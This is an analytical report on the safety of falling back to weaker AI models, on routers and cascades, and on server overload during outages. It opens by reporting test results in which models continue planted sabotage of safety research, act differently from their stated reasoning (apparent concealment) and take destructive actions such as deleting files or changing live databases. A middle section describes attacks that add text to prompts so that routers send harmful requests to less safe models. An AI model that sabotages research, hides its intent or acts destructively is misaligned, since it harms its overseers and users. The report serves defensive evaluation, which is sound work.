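A fallback model may take over after the primary model has begun to do harm. Anthropic's audit had found Mythos 5 more prone than Opus 4.8 to continue harm planted by the testers. The UK AI Security Institute found a larger difference when it gave models a record of an AI agent sabotaging safety research and let them continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, Mythos Preview 2%, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 only 1%. Mythos 5's actions differed from its written reasoning in 69% of the cases where it continued the sabotage and the record included the agent's reasoning, which suggests concealment. Opus 4.8 never showed such a mismatch, but it rarely continued the sabotage.

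For this risk, having Opus 4.8 take over from Fable 5 is much safer than having Fable 5 take over from Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 never started sabotaging research on its own in the institute's tests, so the danger arises only if something else has already gone wrong. The institute also found that all the models could tell these tests from real use when asked to, so they may behave differently in real use.

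Ordinary recklessness shows a similar pattern. Anthropic took internal programming sessions in which a Claude model had taken a destructive action, such as deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had several models continue for up to eight actions. Opus 4.8 acted destructively less often than Mythos 5, and its destructive actions had narrower effects. Every model acted destructively in only 1% to 2% of sessions. But an older model isn't always more careful. In the automated audit, Sonnet 4.6 used tools much more recklessly than Mythos 5.

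In earlier experiments of this kind, models were more likely to act destructively when they continued their own sessions. Anthropic attributes this to how it chose the sessions, since that same model had gone wrong in each one. This suggests that switching models can help simply because the new model has different weaknesses, whether or not it is weaker overall.

Anthropic's audit with safeguards on comes closest to testing classifiers and fallback together. An AI investigator made about 440 attempts to misuse each of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, with up to 50 actions per attempt. All three models had their usual misuse classifiers, and flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8. This happened in more than half of the conversations, yet Fable 5 was less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 alone. Sending only the flagged requests to the weaker model was therefore safer than using the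 weaker model for everything. But the audit didn't include a version of Fable 5 that refused flagged requests, so it can't show how much misuse the fallback itself allowed.

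## Tests of the routers and cascades that choose the model

In Anthropic's audit, misuse classifiers decided which requests went to the weaker model. Most routers and cascades decide by cost and expected quality instead, so a harmful request can reach the weaker model because it looks easy. A router can also malfunction, as GPT-5's did on its launch day, but most of the tests below concern routers that work as designed.

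### How a router picks a model

In the usual design for two models, a router reads the request, estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and chooses the strong model if that estimate is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a request to translate a menu might score 0.15 and go to the weak model, while a request to find the mistake in a proof might score 0.7 and go to the strong one. Raising the threshold saves money by sending more requests to the weak model.

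RouteLLM, a set of routers from 2024, is the standard example in research. According to Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, its routers learned from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question, and from extra comparisons made by a language model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, describe how the four types work:

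- The BERT router is a small language model that predicts whether the strong model will win, tie or lose.
- The matrix factorization router gives each model a score for the request and converts the difference into a probability.
- The similarity-weighted router finds past requests like the new one and counts people's preferences on the closest matches most heavily.
- The Llama router, a retrained Llama 3 8B, predicts how the weak model's answer would score from 1 to 5. Its estimate for the strong model is the chance that the weak one scores below 4.

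All four routers estimate which answer people would prefer, not which model would refuse a harmful request. Moslem and Kelleher cite a benchmark in which routers trained on preferences sent jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models because they routed by the category of the request. Figures from Zhang and colleagues also show that all four routers gave 250 harmful prompts a lower median estimate than exam questions or grade-school math problems, though the gap was tiny for the similarity-weighted router. An operator who set the threshold to split the exam questions evenly would therefore have sent at least half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. Only the BERT and matrix factorization routers rated the harmful prompts lower than open-ended questions.

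Bad training labels can also make a router send too many questions to the weak model. If the weak model gets a certain kind of question right three times in ten, and the developers try each training question only once, about 30% of those questions will be labeled as ones it can handle. The router will then learn from those lucky answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends estimating the success rate from repeated tries. It also reports that RouteLLM's routers worked on pairs of models they hadn't trained on, but less well when the new pair's quality gap followed a different pattern. A company that replaces its weak model and keeps the old router should therefore test the two together.

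### Steering a request to the weak model

If one model behind a router refuses less often than the other, an attacker has a reason to influence the router. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o, as the strong model, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, as the weak one. They gave both models 50 harmful questions, each worded plainly and in four jailbreak versions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these prompts and Mixtral to 76%.

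The two models, Mixtral from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, are old, and the gap between them is far wider than the gaps between the recent Claude models compared earlier. The results show what steering can do when the weak model has poor safety training, so a current service may be much less exposed.

Zhang and colleagues set each router's threshold so that about half of the harmful prompts went to each model. Without steering, 40% to 45% of the prompts got a harmful answer. Tossing a coin to choose the model would have given 43%, so the routers did almost nothing to keep harmful prompts away from Mixtral.

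The attackers put extra text in front of each prompt to lower the router's estimate. One attacker could see the router's scores and repeatedly revised the text to lower them. Another had GPT-4o write the text after studying sample questions. Zhang and colleagues say this second attacker knew nothing about the router, but they picked the sample questions using the same four routers, so the attack may have worked better than it would against an unfamiliar router. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer.

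| Router | No steering | Attacker sees the scores | Attacker uses sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Matrix factorization | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity-weighted | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The matrix factorization router was by far the easiest to steer. The attacker who saw its scores diverted 92% of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o, which left the service almost as unsafe as Mixtral alone. Against the Llama router, the same method failed and sent slightly more prompts to GPT-4o, as did a third attack that used the router's internal calculations. Zhang and colleagues think the strange text made the prompts look more complex, and therefore more likely to be sent to the strong model.

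Steering worked best on short, readable prompts, including the plain questions. Long jailbreak templates were harder to steer, and one that nests a story inside another could hardly be steered with the BERT and similarity-weighted routers. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a prompt that reaches the weak model and one that gets past a refusal. Having to choose offers little protection if the weak model answers plain harmful questions, as some of the small open models described earlier do.

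Steering can also give honest users worse answers, if someone intercepts and alters their requests. On 100 grade-school math problems, GPT-4o got 58 right and Mixtral 14. With the matrix factorization router choosing between them, the score was 38, and steering cut it to 15. Intercepting other people's messages is much harder than changing one's own, so this is probably the less likely attack.

Attackers can also push prompts to the stronger model, which was generally easier on the math problems than pushing them to the weaker one. An attacker who saw the scores got 86% to 99% of the problems meant for Mixtral sent to GPT-4o instead, depending on the router. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a way to run up the operator's bill. But it could be more dangerous than pushing prompts to the weaker model when the attack is hard, because the strong model's help is then worth much more. An operator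 shouldn't count on a router that judges difficulty to keep attackers away from its best model.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the security company Adversa AI claimed in 2025 that adding a short phrase to a harmful request could make ChatGPT's router send it to a cheaper and less secure model.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a detector, RerouteGuard, that checks requests before they reach the router. It compares each request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest tampering. In tests with known attacks, it caught nearly all the altered requests and rarely flagged normal ones. It wrongly flagged about 4% of difficult but harmless questions. Having the four routers vote on where to send a request hardly helped, because text that manipulated one router often worked on the others.

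An attacker who could see the detector's scores never managed to evade it, but one with full access to its internal calculations succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. The larger gap in the evidence is that these tests only covered steering harmless questions to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the detector on their harmful prompts, so nobody knows how well it would stop someone from steering a harmful request to the weak model.

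### Cascades and confident mistakes

A cascade has more information than a router because it decides after the cheaper model has answered. A deferral rule scores that answer and returns it if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it defers by passing the request to a stronger model.

Cascades differ mainly in where the score for an answer comes from. Moslem and Kelleher describe FrugalGPT, in which a small separate model rates each answer, and AutoMix, in which the cheap model checks its own answers. AutoMix also leaves questions that look unsolvable with the cheap model, since paying for the strong model wouldn't help. A cascade for programming has the model write tests for its own code and returns the code if it passes enough of them. That seems risky when the model has misunderstood the task, because its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

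The main weakness of any deferral rule is that it misses confident mistakes. Suppose someone has 14 days to appeal a court decision and asks a service how long they have. The weaker model answers "30 days" with a confidence score of 95%. The threshold is 80%, so the cascade returns that answer without sending the question to the stronger model, which would have given the right deadline.

Suppose the service gets 1,000 such questions. The cheap model answers 700 correctly and 300 incorrectly, and its score reaches the threshold on 600 of the right answers and 120 of the wrong ones. The remaining 280 questions go to the strong model, which gets 90% of them right.

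| Arrangement | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 300 |
| Cascade | 148 |
| Cascade with a perfect strong model | 120 |
| Strong model alone, if 90% right | 100 |

The cascade halves the cheap model's errors. But even a perfect strong model could remove only 28 of the remaining 148, because it never receives the questions behind the other 120. To reduce those, the operator needs a better confidence score or a higher threshold. A higher threshold catches errors efficiently only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

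Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how much a cascade's advantage depends on its confidence signal. The cascade paired a cheap model, GPT-5 nano, with a strong one, Opus 4.8. It asked GPT-5 nano each question five times and treated agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, this signal ranked the right one higher about 90% of the time. With this signal, the cascade beat a random mix of the two models at the same cost by 12 percentage points. When Chen added noise until the signal was little better than chance, the advantage fell to about 1 point.

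In research that Moslem and Kelleher review, models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct, and classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did better. Operators can't use these classifiers with most commercial models, which don't give access to their internals. Small models did as well as large ones on the fifth of questions where the small models' confidence was highest, which gives some support to strict confidence thresholds. But a service that accepted only those answers would still have to pay for the strong model on the other four-fifths.

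Routing by a quality score could also handle misuse badly. Clear and complete instructions for something dangerous might score well and go straight to the user, while a refusal might score as a failed answer and send the request to the strong model. The attacker would then get the second chance that made retrying so risky in the earlier calculation. A separate check for harmful requests would avoid this, but a confidence threshold alone can't.

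Bhatti and Vaddina tested cascades on AgentDojo, a collection of tests with planted instructions. They compared 96 cascades with the best that single models could do for the same planned cost, choosing both on training data. Only 16 cascades did less harm, by at most half a percentage point, and six of those turned out to cost more than the single-model alternative. Thirteen of the 16 also completed enough of the user's tasks, but in 12 of these the benefit came from the cheap model, which its developer had trained to resist injection and which would have been just as safe, and cheaper, on its own.

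Passing requests on made a real difference in only one of the 13 cascades. Its cheap model was Command R+, an older model from Cohere. The cascade did harm in 0.3% of cases, compared with 5.9% for Command R+ alone. An attacker who could stop the cascade from passing requests on would therefore cause about 20 times as much harm, but Bhatti and Vaddina assumed an attacker could do this and didn't test a method.

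### Requests that defeat every model

Passing a request on helps only if the next model succeeds where the previous one failed. Chen gave 330 competition math problems to 67 models, from tiny open ones to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%. No router or cascade that returns one of these models' answers could therefore get more than 94.8% right. The most it could gain over the best single model is

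largest possible gain = share the best model gets wrong − share every model gets wrong

The best model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, and every model got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, so choosing between models could have gained at most 11.2 percentage points. Because 17 is a small number, the true share of problems that every model gets wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Whether models all fail on the same questions depends heavily on the form of the question. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models got the answer right. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. With many models and only a few options, at least one model usually guesses correctly. Most people ask chatbots open-ended questions, so multiple-choice results probably make a second model look more useful than it would be.

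Developers often judge whether models complement each other by how strongly the errors of each pair are correlated. This can miss failures that a larger group shares. Imagine three models, A, B and C, and four questions:

| Question | Models that fail, first group | Models that fail, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

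In both groups, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one. The pairwise correlations are identical, but only the first group has a question that every model fails. On the math problems, a standard estimate from the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would fail on 2.1% of them, less than half the true figure.

For a service with one primary model and one fallback model, the pairwise figure is enough. A service with a chain of three fallback models should count the shared failures directly. These are likely to be slightly more common if all the models come from one company. On a mix of standard tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder exam, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38.

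Chen measured wrong answers, and Bhatti and Vaddina provide comparable figures for harmful ones. They used HELM Safety, a public benchmark with the answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests, and counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges marked it so. They drew random groups of models and compared the safest single model in each group with an ideal router that, for each request, picks a model that answers safely if the group has one.

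| Models in the group | Harmful answers, safest single model | Harmful answers, ideal router |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.6% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| 44 | 3.3% | 0% |

With two models, even an ideal router would prevent only about a quarter of the harmful answers, because both models fail on the rest. The result is much better with all 44 models because at least one will nearly always refuse, but few services choose among more than a handful.

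### Routers that try to reduce harm

Bhatti and Vaddina also built a real router for HELM Safety. It was trained to predict from a request's wording how likely each model was to give a harmful answer, and it sent each new request to the model with the lowest predicted risk. Whether this does less harm than using one good model for everything depends on how that single model is chosen.

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of the requests available in advance, and model B to 12%. On later requests, A's rate is 20% and B's is 14%. An operator choosing in advance would have picked A, so a router that achieves 17% is an improvement. A researcher who looks at the later results first would compare the router with B and conclude that it failed. Choosing the fixed model in hindsight lowers the rate the router has to beat by 6 percentage points.

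Bhatti and Vaddina found that at least one major routing benchmark uses hindsight to pick the fixed model it compares routers with. They measured the effect on HELM Safety. When they divided the requests at random, so that the router had trained on every category of harm, hindsight lowered the fixed model's rate of harmful answers by only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the number of models. When they held out whole categories, so that the router faced unfamiliar kinds of harm, the effect rose to between 4.5 and 11.3 points. The flawed comparison is therefore most misleading for unfamiliar attacks, which are a large part of what safety routing is for.

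The table gives the rates of harmful answers in held-out categories from a separate run of the same test. In that run, hindsight improved the results by 4.3 to 11.3 points.

| Models in the group | Fixed model chosen with hindsight | Fixed model chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

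The router always did worse than the model chosen with hindsight and always did slightly better, on average, than the one chosen in advance. But in 82% to 91% of the groups, depending on their size, it sent every held-out request to the fixed model that an operator would have chosen in advance.

The reason lies in how Bhatti and Vaddina tuned the router. Its score for each model was

score = λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted harm

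The router relies entirely on the request when λ is 1, but when λ is 0 it ignores the request and always picks the model with the lowest average. Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ by what worked on held-out training categories, and the value they chose was nearly always 0. For groups of two, 98% of the router's average gain came from picking a better fixed model, and for larger groups all of it did.

Ignoring the request was sensible, because its wording was little help in predicting unfamiliar harms. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from the same model, the router ranked their risks correctly 65% of the time when the category was new and 86% when it was familiar. With familiar categories, the router sent different requests to different models and beat the fixed model chosen with hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Routing by predicted harm can therefore work well against known kinds of misuse,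 but for new kinds an operator would do about as well by carefully choosing one model for all requests.

The size of the hindsight effect depends on the data. Without the copyright category, the difference between held-out and random divisions shrank from 4.1 points to 1.1 for groups of two. With all 44 models, the effect was 11.3 points when either judge could mark an answer as harmful, but 1.2 points when one of the judges decided alone. Bhatti and Vaddina examined seven safety datasets, and the effect for groups of two was below 1 point on the other six. Three of the seven passed the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

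Routers may also do poorly on difficult requests. Bhatti and Vaddina ran simulations with an artificial risk signal and measured how harm changed when the router departed from a fixed model chosen in advance. Departing raised harm by less than 1 point on requests that few models answered harmfully, but by 33 points on requests that 50% to 70% of models answered harmfully. A service that switches models mainly for its most dangerous requests would be relying on the router where it did worst in these simulations.

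For agents, a router that chooses a model before the task begins also cannot account for an injection that may arrive later, in a file or web page. On AgentDojo, even an ideal router of this kind would have reduced harm by no more than 2 points, because one model was already nearly perfect. Adding defenses to a single model reduced harm far more. On one family of attacks, the strongest defense cut GPT-4o's harm rate from 48% to 7%. An operator with a vulnerable agent may therefore gain more from protecting its current model than from choosing among models.

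### Routers that settle on one model

Routers designed to save money also tend to settle on one model, but it is usually the strongest. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested several routers on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models. As they raised the spending limit, some routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4, the most expensive model. An ideal router that chose the cheapest of the models that answered equally well would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

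Lai and colleagues traced this to the same difference between how a model does on average and how it does on an individual request. They divided each router's score into the model's average score and an adjustment for the request, then looked at cases where a cheap and an expensive model did equally well. A regression-based router chose the expensive model 98% of the time. It did so 99% of the time using only the averages, and about half the time using only the adjustments. The router had learned which models are good in general, and this outweighed whatever it had learned about the request.

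Other tests suggest that a request contains little that helps a router choose a model. Chen tried four routers on 15 models, where an ideal router would have gained 4.4 percentage points over always using Opus 4.8. The best of the four captured 9% of that gain, which could easily be chance. Another lost more than an ideal router would have gained. GPT-5 mini, asked to choose a model after reading a summary of each one's strengths, picked the best overall model every time. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports a router that captured 14% of the possible gain when models had limited room to reason. The router was given each model's limit. Without that information, it did slightly better on unfamiliar subjects, another sign that what a router learns may not carry over.

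Moslem and Kelleher cite research showing that a router can do well on common summary scores simply because the strong model behind it is good. A fairer evaluation would report how well the router separates requests the weak model can handle from those it can't.

A router that settles on the strongest model mostly wastes money, and it exposes few users to a weaker one. To reduce the waste, Lai and colleagues built a router that prefers the cheaper model when two do about equally well, and it cut costs with little loss of quality. This approach carries more risk. The tests measured the quality of answers to ordinary questions, but two models that do equally well on exams can differ greatly in how often they refuse malicious requests, as the Claude models did, and breaking ties by price would ignore that difference.

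A router trained only to avoid harm may choose a model that refuses too many harmless requests. In Bhatti and Vaddina, the model with the lowest harm of the 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. When the two judges ranked the models by how rarely they refused harmless requests, their top fives had only one model in common, so changing the judge could change which fallback model an operator chooses.

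## Models and measurements of sudden traffic shifts

A router moves requests to a weaker model one at a time, but an outage can move most of a service's traffic there within seconds. The fallback model may then fail for reasons largely unrelated to its ability or safety training. It receives more requests than usual and different kinds of requests. It also has none of the cached computation that made the primary model fast, and the classifiers that screen its traffic have more to check.

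### An overload that outlasts the fault

The numbers in this example are invented. A primary pool of servers handles 1,000 requests a second and then fails. The fallback pool can serve 400 a second. Apps that get no answer within 30 seconds send the request again, up to three times, so each request can produce up to four attempts.

Even without retries, 600 requests a second would go unanswered. How much worse retries make this depends on how the fallback pool handles the excess. If it immediately rejects the excess, and doing so uses none of its capacity, it still answers 400 requests a second, and traffic settles at about 3,300 attempts a second. If it queues the excess, the wait soon passes 30 seconds. The servers then work on attempts whose senders have already given up, so almost no requests are answered in time, and traffic approaches 4,000 attempts a second.

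Now suppose the primary pool comes back with an empty queue and can handle 1,200 requests a second. It could keep up with the 1,000 new requests a second, but at first 3,000 retries a second arrive as well. The queue grows by 2,800 attempts a second, and after about 13 seconds the wait exceeds 30 seconds. From then on, new attempts time out before the servers reach them and come back as retries, so the pool stays overloaded even though the original fault has been repaired. If every app stopped retrying half a minute after the repair, the pool would have 84,000 attempts queued and spare capacity for only 200 a second, so it would need another seven minutes to clear the queue.

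In a metastable failure, a trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced this framework. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) then drew on a search of hundreds of public incident reports to describe 22 such failures at 11 organizations. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the study, and engineers ended more than half by shedding load, for example by dropping or throttling requests. The sample leans toward severe failures because companies seldom publish reports on small ones, and the researchers sometimes had to infer the feedback loop from a thin description.

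Huang and colleagues also prove that if retries are the only thing that multiplies the work, a service always recovers as long as its normal load is below its capacity divided by the maximum number of attempts per request. With four attempts, the primary pool in the example would be sure to recover only if it normally handled fewer than 300 requests a second. Few companies would leave three-quarters of their AI chips idle, so most services probably run at loads where a bad enough trigger can keep them from recovering.

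### Retries in a language-model server

The closest real measurement to the invented example comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one chip at 60% of its capacity, then raised the traffic to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds. Each simulated client gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times. In the invented example, the fallback pool receives 2.5 times its capacity when the primary pool fails.

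With retries on, none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge were answered in time. For most of that period, the server completed work at 95% to 98% of its capacity, but the work was for clients that had already left. With retries off, normal service returned within eight or nine minutes. Two other small models behaved the same way. After a milder surge, at 1.5 times capacity, all three recovered even with retries on.

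Stopping work on a request once its sender gave up helped only a little, and 13% to 38% of the later calls got through, depending on the model. Zhang and Wang traced the reason in one model, where a retry usually reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its deadline, so the server had barely started on it when it had to stop. The server's own count of the text it had processed also missed a third to half of the work, which would mislead an engineer who used it to judge the load.

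Two other remedies restored service. One limited retries to 10% of first attempts, but about half of the calls made during the surge still went unanswered, roughly as many as with no remedy. The other attached each retry to the attempt already running, and every call got an answer, though some were late. A service that switches models can't use this second method for requests already under way, because a retry sent to the fallback model can't join work that the primary model has begun.

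Another company's model can have a much lower request limit than the one in the example. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of faults in services that use several AI providers, includes a simulation in which 100 requests fail over at the same moment to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. If they all retry at fixed intervals, they hit the limit together each time. The catalog recommends making each wait longer than the last and adding some randomness to spread out the retries.

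### Prompts that the fallback model has to read again

Continuing a long conversation takes little computation because the servers store the results of processing the earlier text. When the next message arrives, the model processes only the new text. A different model normally can't use those stored results.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a prompt has 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the primary model has stored 90% of it. The primary model has to process only 2,000 tokens, but the fallback model has nothing stored and has to process all 20,000, ten times as many. If engineers measured the fallback pool's capacity of 400 requests a second with 90% of each prompt stored, and prompt processing limits that capacity, the pool will at first handle only 40 requests a second. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary software. A database that can answer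 300 queries a second can support 3,000 if a cache handles 90% of them, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

The extra work should fade as the fallback model builds up its own cache, but only if it has enough memory for all the conversations it has taken over. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* what can happen when a server lacks that memory. They replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, in which the median prompt had 25,600 tokens and 98% of the text repeated the previous call. They then doubled the arrival rate of new sessions for ten minutes.

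The server did not recover in the following hour. The share of prompt text it could reuse fell from 95% to 27%, the text it had to process rose more than tenfold, and the median wait for the first word of an answer rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute. By the researchers' measure of sessions served well, output for sessions that began in that hour was 88% lower than without the surge. Slower answers kept sessions open longer, so more of them competed for memory, the server discarded more stored text, and answers became slower still. This loop can occur without retried requests. There was also little warning, since the server was using only a twelfth of its prompt-processing capacity before the surge. In a second experiment, ending the extra sessions restored service within two minutes.

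Lu and colleagues used the same model throughout, and their server started with its stored text in place. A fallback pool that takes over thousands of half-finished agent sessions starts without that text, so it could fall into this trap more easily. Returning to the primary model can also add work, because that model may have discarded its stored text by the time Claude Code switches back.

Anthropic's prices reflect this processing. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a customer who switches models normally pays 1.25 or 2 times the basic input price for the text the new model has to store. When a classifier causes the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic charges 10% of the basic price instead, as if Opus 4.8 had already stored the text. This lowers the customer's bill, but Opus 4.8 presumably still has to process the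 text.

### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company almost never uses fallback, which it defines as getting the same result by a different mechanism. Amazon prefers failover, in which another copy of the same system takes over. By these definitions, moving from one group of Opus 5 servers to another is failover, while moving to a weaker model is fallback.

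The main argument is that a backup that runs only in emergencies is hard to test, because engineers can't easily reproduce those conditions. Its faults can stay hidden for years and then appear when something else has already gone wrong. Amazon's example is from about 2001, when its website began to show shipping speeds. Each web server kept the speeds in a cache and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which depended on the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

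Amazon also asks why a company would trust a backup in an emergency if it doesn't trust it the rest of the time. For AI models, a reasonable answer is that the weaker model is reliable enough but gives worse answers. The argument about hidden faults also applies only partly, because models such as Opus 4.8 serve customers directly every day, so their faults can be noticed. But the switch itself seldom runs, and the fallback model seldom handles several times its usual load.

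The switch can hide faults. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to ask for the fallback in every request. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons, regenerated answers and the steps after a tool call often build their own requests and can silently omit the setting, and that usage statistics will be wrong if a company records the model it requested instead of the one that answered. Someone would probably notice such mistakes within days with Fable 5, because its classifiers fire often, but a setting that matters only in an outage could stay wrong for a year.

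### Planned degradation and drills

Other engineers accept fallbacks if they are planned and tested. DoorDash, the delivery company, acknowledges that fallbacks usually perform worse than the main system but considers them a good last resort in an outage. In *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, Amazon's cloud division recommends designing services that can keep working without some of their parts. Even the article against fallback accepts one that is essential, provided that engineers run it in production as often as possible.

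The best evidence for planning comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *HiLO*, Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier incident in which each part of Bing protected itself from overload in its own way. A traffic spike lasting less than ten minutes overloaded a shared AI model service. The service stayed up, but the parts that depended on it kept calling it. The share of repeated searches that returned identical results fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

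Bing now has six states for web search, from full quality to heavily reduced. The more reduced states examine fewer documents, call AI models less often or use versions that need less computation. Engineers test each combination of these reductions in advance, including on a small share of real users, and a controller moves the whole product from one state to another as load rises. In January 2026 the system handled nine traffic surges, the largest at 2.38 times the normal peak. Bing's main relevance score never fell by more than 0.425 points, compared with 1.11 in the earlier incident. Availability stayed above 99.95%, as it had under the old arrangement, so the gain was in the quality of the results.

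Bing also ran 16 planned capacity tests that month. Amazon's argument supports drills like these, but they can be too mild to reveal problems. When engineers gradually raised the load to about twice the normal peak, the relevance score hardly moved, even without the new system. It took both a sudden spike and a recent software change to cause the earlier incident. A realistic drill for a model fallback would shift traffic abruptly, with the fallback model's stored text missing and the apps' retries switched on.

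Load shedding makes a drill or a real outage less dangerous, because the servers refuse what they can't handle before it joins a queue. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto et al., 2026) describes a Meta system that does this for more than 300 million AI requests a day. In a replay of traffic without a limit, the servers stayed busy but completed nothing before its deadline. Meta's system keeps refused work and tries it again later, which is possible because no user is waiting for the result. A chatbot would have to tell 600 of the 1,000 users in the example to come back later, but the other 400 would get an answer.

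### Switching to smaller models under load

Moving everyone to a smaller, faster model seems a natural way to relieve congestion. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, shows mathematically how it can backfire if users who get a poor answer ask again. For a strong model that always satisfies the user, the comparison depends on

effective time per request = time per answer / (1 − share of answers that lead to another request)

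In Sanabria's example, the strong model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and the weak one takes 60. The weak model's answers disappoint users 60% of the time, and 80% of those users ask again, so 48% of its answers lead to another request. Counting these repeats, the weak model takes an average of 60 / 0.52, or about 115 milliseconds, to resolve a request. A data center that could resolve 30,000 requests a second with the strong model can resolve only 26,000 with the weak one. If 33,300 new requests arrive each second, the queue grows more than twice as fast after the switch as before it.

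The service can also get stuck on the weak model. Suppose demand drops to 20,000 requests a second and the service returns to the strong model once fewer than 2,200 requests are in progress. The strong model would settle at 2,000, but the weak model settles at about 2,300, so the service never switches back.

At these speeds, however, the switch backfires only if more than 40% of the weak model's answers lead to another request. That seems high for everyday questions, but perhaps not for difficult programming work. Sanabria proposes moving only the users least likely to notice. In the example, moving 30% of the traffic before the surge keeps the system below capacity. The theory assumes that users ask again immediately, and the 60% figure is only an illustration, so measurements of real users could change the result considerably.

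In experiments with real servers, a modest shift toward smaller models was enough to avoid a serious slowdown. Da and Kalyvianaki (2026), in *RouteBalance*, built a router that chose among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, based on how busy each server was and how well each model would answer. As traffic rose from 12 to 42 requests a second, the largest model's share of requests fell from 39% to 32%. A router that ignored load kept sending 55% of requests to that model, which multiplied the average response time by 2.4 when traffic was heavy.

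*MorphServe* (2025) keeps the same model but temporarily replaces some of its layers with less precise (quantized) copies when load rises. That may be the safer kind of fallback, since the limited evidence on quantization shows no clear loss of resistance to jailbreaks. *Cascadia* (2025) tests cascades of DeepSeek models and compares them with an earlier system that arranges its models according to load.

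These studies measure speed, cost or throughput, usually along with the quality of ordinary answers. The Bing study also measures availability and the consistency of results. None of the studies lists refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompt injections among its measures. A service could therefore meet every target in this research while its fallback model helped several times as many attackers as its main model. Under Bing's method, engineers test each reduced state before using it, so they could easily add a set of harmful requests to the test.

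### Attackers and safety checks during an outage

An overloaded fallback model answers fewer requests of every kind, so it may well help fewer attackers in total than the primary model did. The risk per answer could still rise if attackers make up more of the traffic. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do. Their share could grow if they watched for outages and tried then, or if they retried more often than honest users. If honest users gave up after one attempt while attackers' software made four, attacks would rise from one in 1,000 attempts to about four in 1,000. But honest companies also use software that retries automatically.

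The mix also changes in more predictable ways. *FineServe* (2026), a study of traffic to many models, found that usage patterns shift over days to months and differ with model size and design. It warns that some groups of small models have especially volatile traffic, so companies may give them too little capacity. A small fallback model could therefore be short of capacity before an outage begins, and during the outage it would also receive long documents and agent sessions that its usual users rarely send.

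Safety checks may be the weakest point, because classifiers also need computing capacity. In the invented example, a fallback pool that turns away excess traffic answers 400 of about 3,300 attempts a second. Suppose the classifiers can check only half of the attempts. If the service blocks the unchecked attempts, more honest users go without an answer. If it lets unchecked attempts through, about 200 of the 400 answers each second go to unscreened requests. With one attack in 1,000 attempts, an unscreened attack would get an answer every five seconds, unless the fallback model refused. The service could avoid this problem by turning away the excess before the classifiers check it, since 400 attempts a second is less than they normally handle.

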